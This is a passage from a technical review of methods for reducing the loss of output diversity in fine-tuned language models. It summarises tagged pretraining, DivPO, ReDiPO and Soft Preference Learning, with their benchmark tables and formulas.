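$R$ is how often the pretrained model would produce each kind of content, and $Q^{*}$ is how a tuned model would write it. Ordinary SFT changes both, so a model that learns to write well from a narrow set of examples also learns to write about the same subjects.

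To separate the choice of content from the writing itself, a language model first adds tags before each pretraining passage, giving its topic, location, people and so on. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the loss excludes them, so training improves the writing without directly teaching the model which tags to choose. When asked for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then a story to match.

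Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes and had each write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled eight features of every story, including its location, genre and main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of the labels:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
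| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The abstract's figure of six times less collapse comes from the largest model, whose entropy fell by 0.26, compared with 1.68 under ordinary SFT. In the other two models, the fall was 3.7 and 2.3 times smaller.

In the last row, the same model with the same weights wrote varied stories when it began with tags and repetitive ones when it didn't. Its variety was therefore still available, but only through the tags. Adding tags during SFT alone had little effect, so developers can't use this method to repair a model they have already pretrained.

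The method reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest model averaged 62.3% over nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. At the same judged quality, its stories were also much more varied. But these are small models, and tagging a full-sized pretraining collection would take a lot of computation. The features used for scoring also overlap with the tags, which favours this method on the story test. The results on three sets of chat prompts avoid that problem by using embedding distance, and they also showed a broad increase in variety.

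To test how much the data matters, Springer and colleagues also tuned their largest model on sets of about 200,000 simple stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the model's own stories were more varied in topic when the training stories were. The variety in the data had much less effect with annotation-anchored training. This experiment is stronger evidence for the role of data than the comparison of Olmo 3's training routes, because only the mix of stories changed.

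### Why larger models can lose more

NoveltyBench showed that larger tuned models often give fewer distinct answers, but it left open whether their base models were already less varied. Springer and colleagues compared released base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so post-training reduced variety more in the larger models of these two families.

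They think larger models lose more variety because these models fit the tuning data more closely. In their experiments, models that gave higher probability to unseen tuning examples wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. In some of the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, survey answers instead became more varied with more training. This also fits the explanation, because the tuning data in those experiments contained many people's answers to each question.

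The evidence on model size is incomplete. Llama 3's tuned versions had preference training as well as SFT, so we can't tell from the released models which step caused the larger loss. In the three models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, SFT caused drops of 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68, in order of model size, so the drop didn't increase steadily with size.

### Choosing different preference pairs

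DPO learns only from the difference between the two answers in each pair, so developers can change what it rewards by changing how they choose the pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues do this with DivPO. For each prompt, they sample many answers from the model and score them with a reward model. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one pool, and answers near the bottom form another. The setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range each pool covers. DivPO then pairs the most unusual answer in the top pool, as the preferred answer, with the most common kind of answer in the bottom pool, and trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

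Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about a pet for a small flat. It suggests a cat five times (with a reward of 1.0), a goldfish once (0.9), a large dog three times (0.1) and a horse once (0). Ordinary selection would prefer the cat, the best answer, and reject the horse, the worst. DivPO would prefer the goldfish and reject the dog, which makes a good but rare answer more likely and a bad but frequent one less likely. This may also reduce the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

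Lanchantin and colleagues tried using the model's own probabilities, word frequency and another model's judgement to decide which answers are unusual. When they trained Llama to invent people, DivPO produced up to 30% more variety in names, cities and jobs than the original model, and up to 45.6% more than a version of DPO that kept sampling new answers during training. In another task, where a model chose five keywords for a story, they report a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with about the same win rates as standard methods.

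DivPO can only choose among answers that the tuned model still gives. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore take some of the candidates from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, has these steps:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the tuned model.
2. Have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their content.
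3. Remove unsafe answers and those that a reward model scores well below the tuned model's average.
4. Score each remaining answer by its distance from the most similar other answer, $D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$, where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding.
5. Pair answers with similar rewards, prefer the one with the higher $D$, and keep the quarter of pairs with the largest differences.

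They then trained the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO, using about 5,500 open-ended prompts. The table gives the number of distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Tuned | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Tuned, then DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| Tuned, then DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| Tuned, then ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

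ReDiPO raised the scores by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed them by 0%, −6% and −4%. The 134% gain looks large partly because Qwen3 started with a low score. ReDiPO closed 55% of the gap to the base model for Qwen3, 72% for OLMo 3 and 62% for Llama. Asked to name a combat sport, Llama gave the same sentence about boxing ten times after ordinary DPO, but after ReDiPO it also named wrestling, judo and karate.

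These results don't mean that DivPO never works. Samuel and colleagues used their own version, which measured rarity by the model's probabilities, and tested it on prompts unlike those used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same prompt in their test with invented people.

The other scores changed little. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, Qwen3 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 while the other two rose slightly. Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests than before. But these tests use other prompts and score one answer at a time, so they don't measure the quality of the additional answers on NoveltyBench.

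Samuel and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for OLMo 3. Choosing pairs at random gave 5.8 distinct answers, barely more than the original 5.6, and skipping the rewriting gave 6.6. Removing the quality filter gave 7.2, so the filter had little effect on variety. Rewriting sometimes changed the content, though. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found that 30% of Qwen3's had lost the original topic.

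A rival method, DDPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by the diversity of the preferred answer. In a separate comparison on Qwen3, DDPO gave 6.8 distinct answers and ReDiPO gave 5.9. But DDPO scored 5.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.4 for ReDiPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8%. Pairing answers of similar quality, as Samuel and colleagues do, seems to keep most of the benefits of tuning. Their results show that the ordinary DPO loss can make answers more varied if the pairs reward variety.

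### Separating variety from the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the method proposed by Slocum and colleagues, changes the objective instead of the pairs. The KL penalty in DPO's objective does two jobs with one setting, $\beta$: it favours varied answers, and it favours answers that the reference model finds likely. Soft Preference Learning gives each job its own setting:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

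The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

and the best possible model is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\, e^{\,r/\alpha}$$

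If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is ordinary DPO. The table uses the pets from before, where the cat has a reward of 1.0, the other two have 0.8, and the reference model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Objective | Cat | Hamster | Goldfish | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 1.56 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.2 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 2.15 |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha$ = 0.2, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 66% | 19% | 15% | 2.40 |

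Raising $\beta$ in DPO weakens the effect of the rewards but keeps the reference model's own preference for cats. Raising only $\alpha$ weakens both.

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature applied to the best DPO model's probabilities for whole answers. Slocum and colleagues point out that this preserves the order of answers from most to least likely, which ordinary temperature may not. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a higher temperature, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six, it also beat methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

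It isn't obvious from the formula why the text should stay coherent, since a higher $\alpha$ also makes nonsense more likely. Perhaps it's because preference pairs contain very little nonsense, so training mostly evens out the probabilities of real answers.

Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but the extra variety helped on hard ones. With 128 attempts at the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than ordinary DPO and 4% better than DPO at a higher temperature.

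For contested questions, developers might prefer to set the mix of views directly. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target share $q(s)$ for each view $s$ and penalising the model for departing from it. If reward training alone would give the shares $p(s)$, the best compromise is proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. For example, if reward training would produce one view 98% of the time, the target is an even split and $a$ is 0.5, the shares become 87.5% and 12.5%. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as reward training left them. In two preliminary experiments, their version of this brought a Llama model closer to the target on one value while rewards pushed it to one side on another. Someone still has to decide what the right shares are.

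### Different names, similar stories

Slocum and colleagues print two doctor stories that the DPO model generated at the normal temperature, and both are about a Dr Amelia with an ailing father. Two stories generated with Soft Preference Learning are about Dr Alanna, whose mother has cancer, and Dr Emma Hughes, whose sister is unconscious. The details differ, but all four stories are about a doctor with a sick or frail relative. Four examples prove little, and the prompt asked for a relative, but they show how a method could improve some measures of variety and leave the plot much the same.

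*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, argues that this is a general problem. It examines two features of creative writing: the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Both became more uniform even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies these preferences.

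The paper calls the usual tests surface-level, giving word-based and embedding-based measures as examples. That description fits Self-BLEU and counts of different first names. It fits less well for NoveltyBench, which relies on people's judgements of whether two answers really differ, and for the eight labels Springer and colleagues used, which include narrative structure. But an average over those labels can rise because names and places vary more, even if the stories' structure does not vary more.

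*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on diversity rarely specifies which properties of a story are worth preserving. Several of the remedies could target such properties. Annotation-anchored training could add a tag for the emotional arc, and ReDiPO could favour answers with unusual arcs instead of unusual embeddings. Either change would protect only the features a developer had thought to include.
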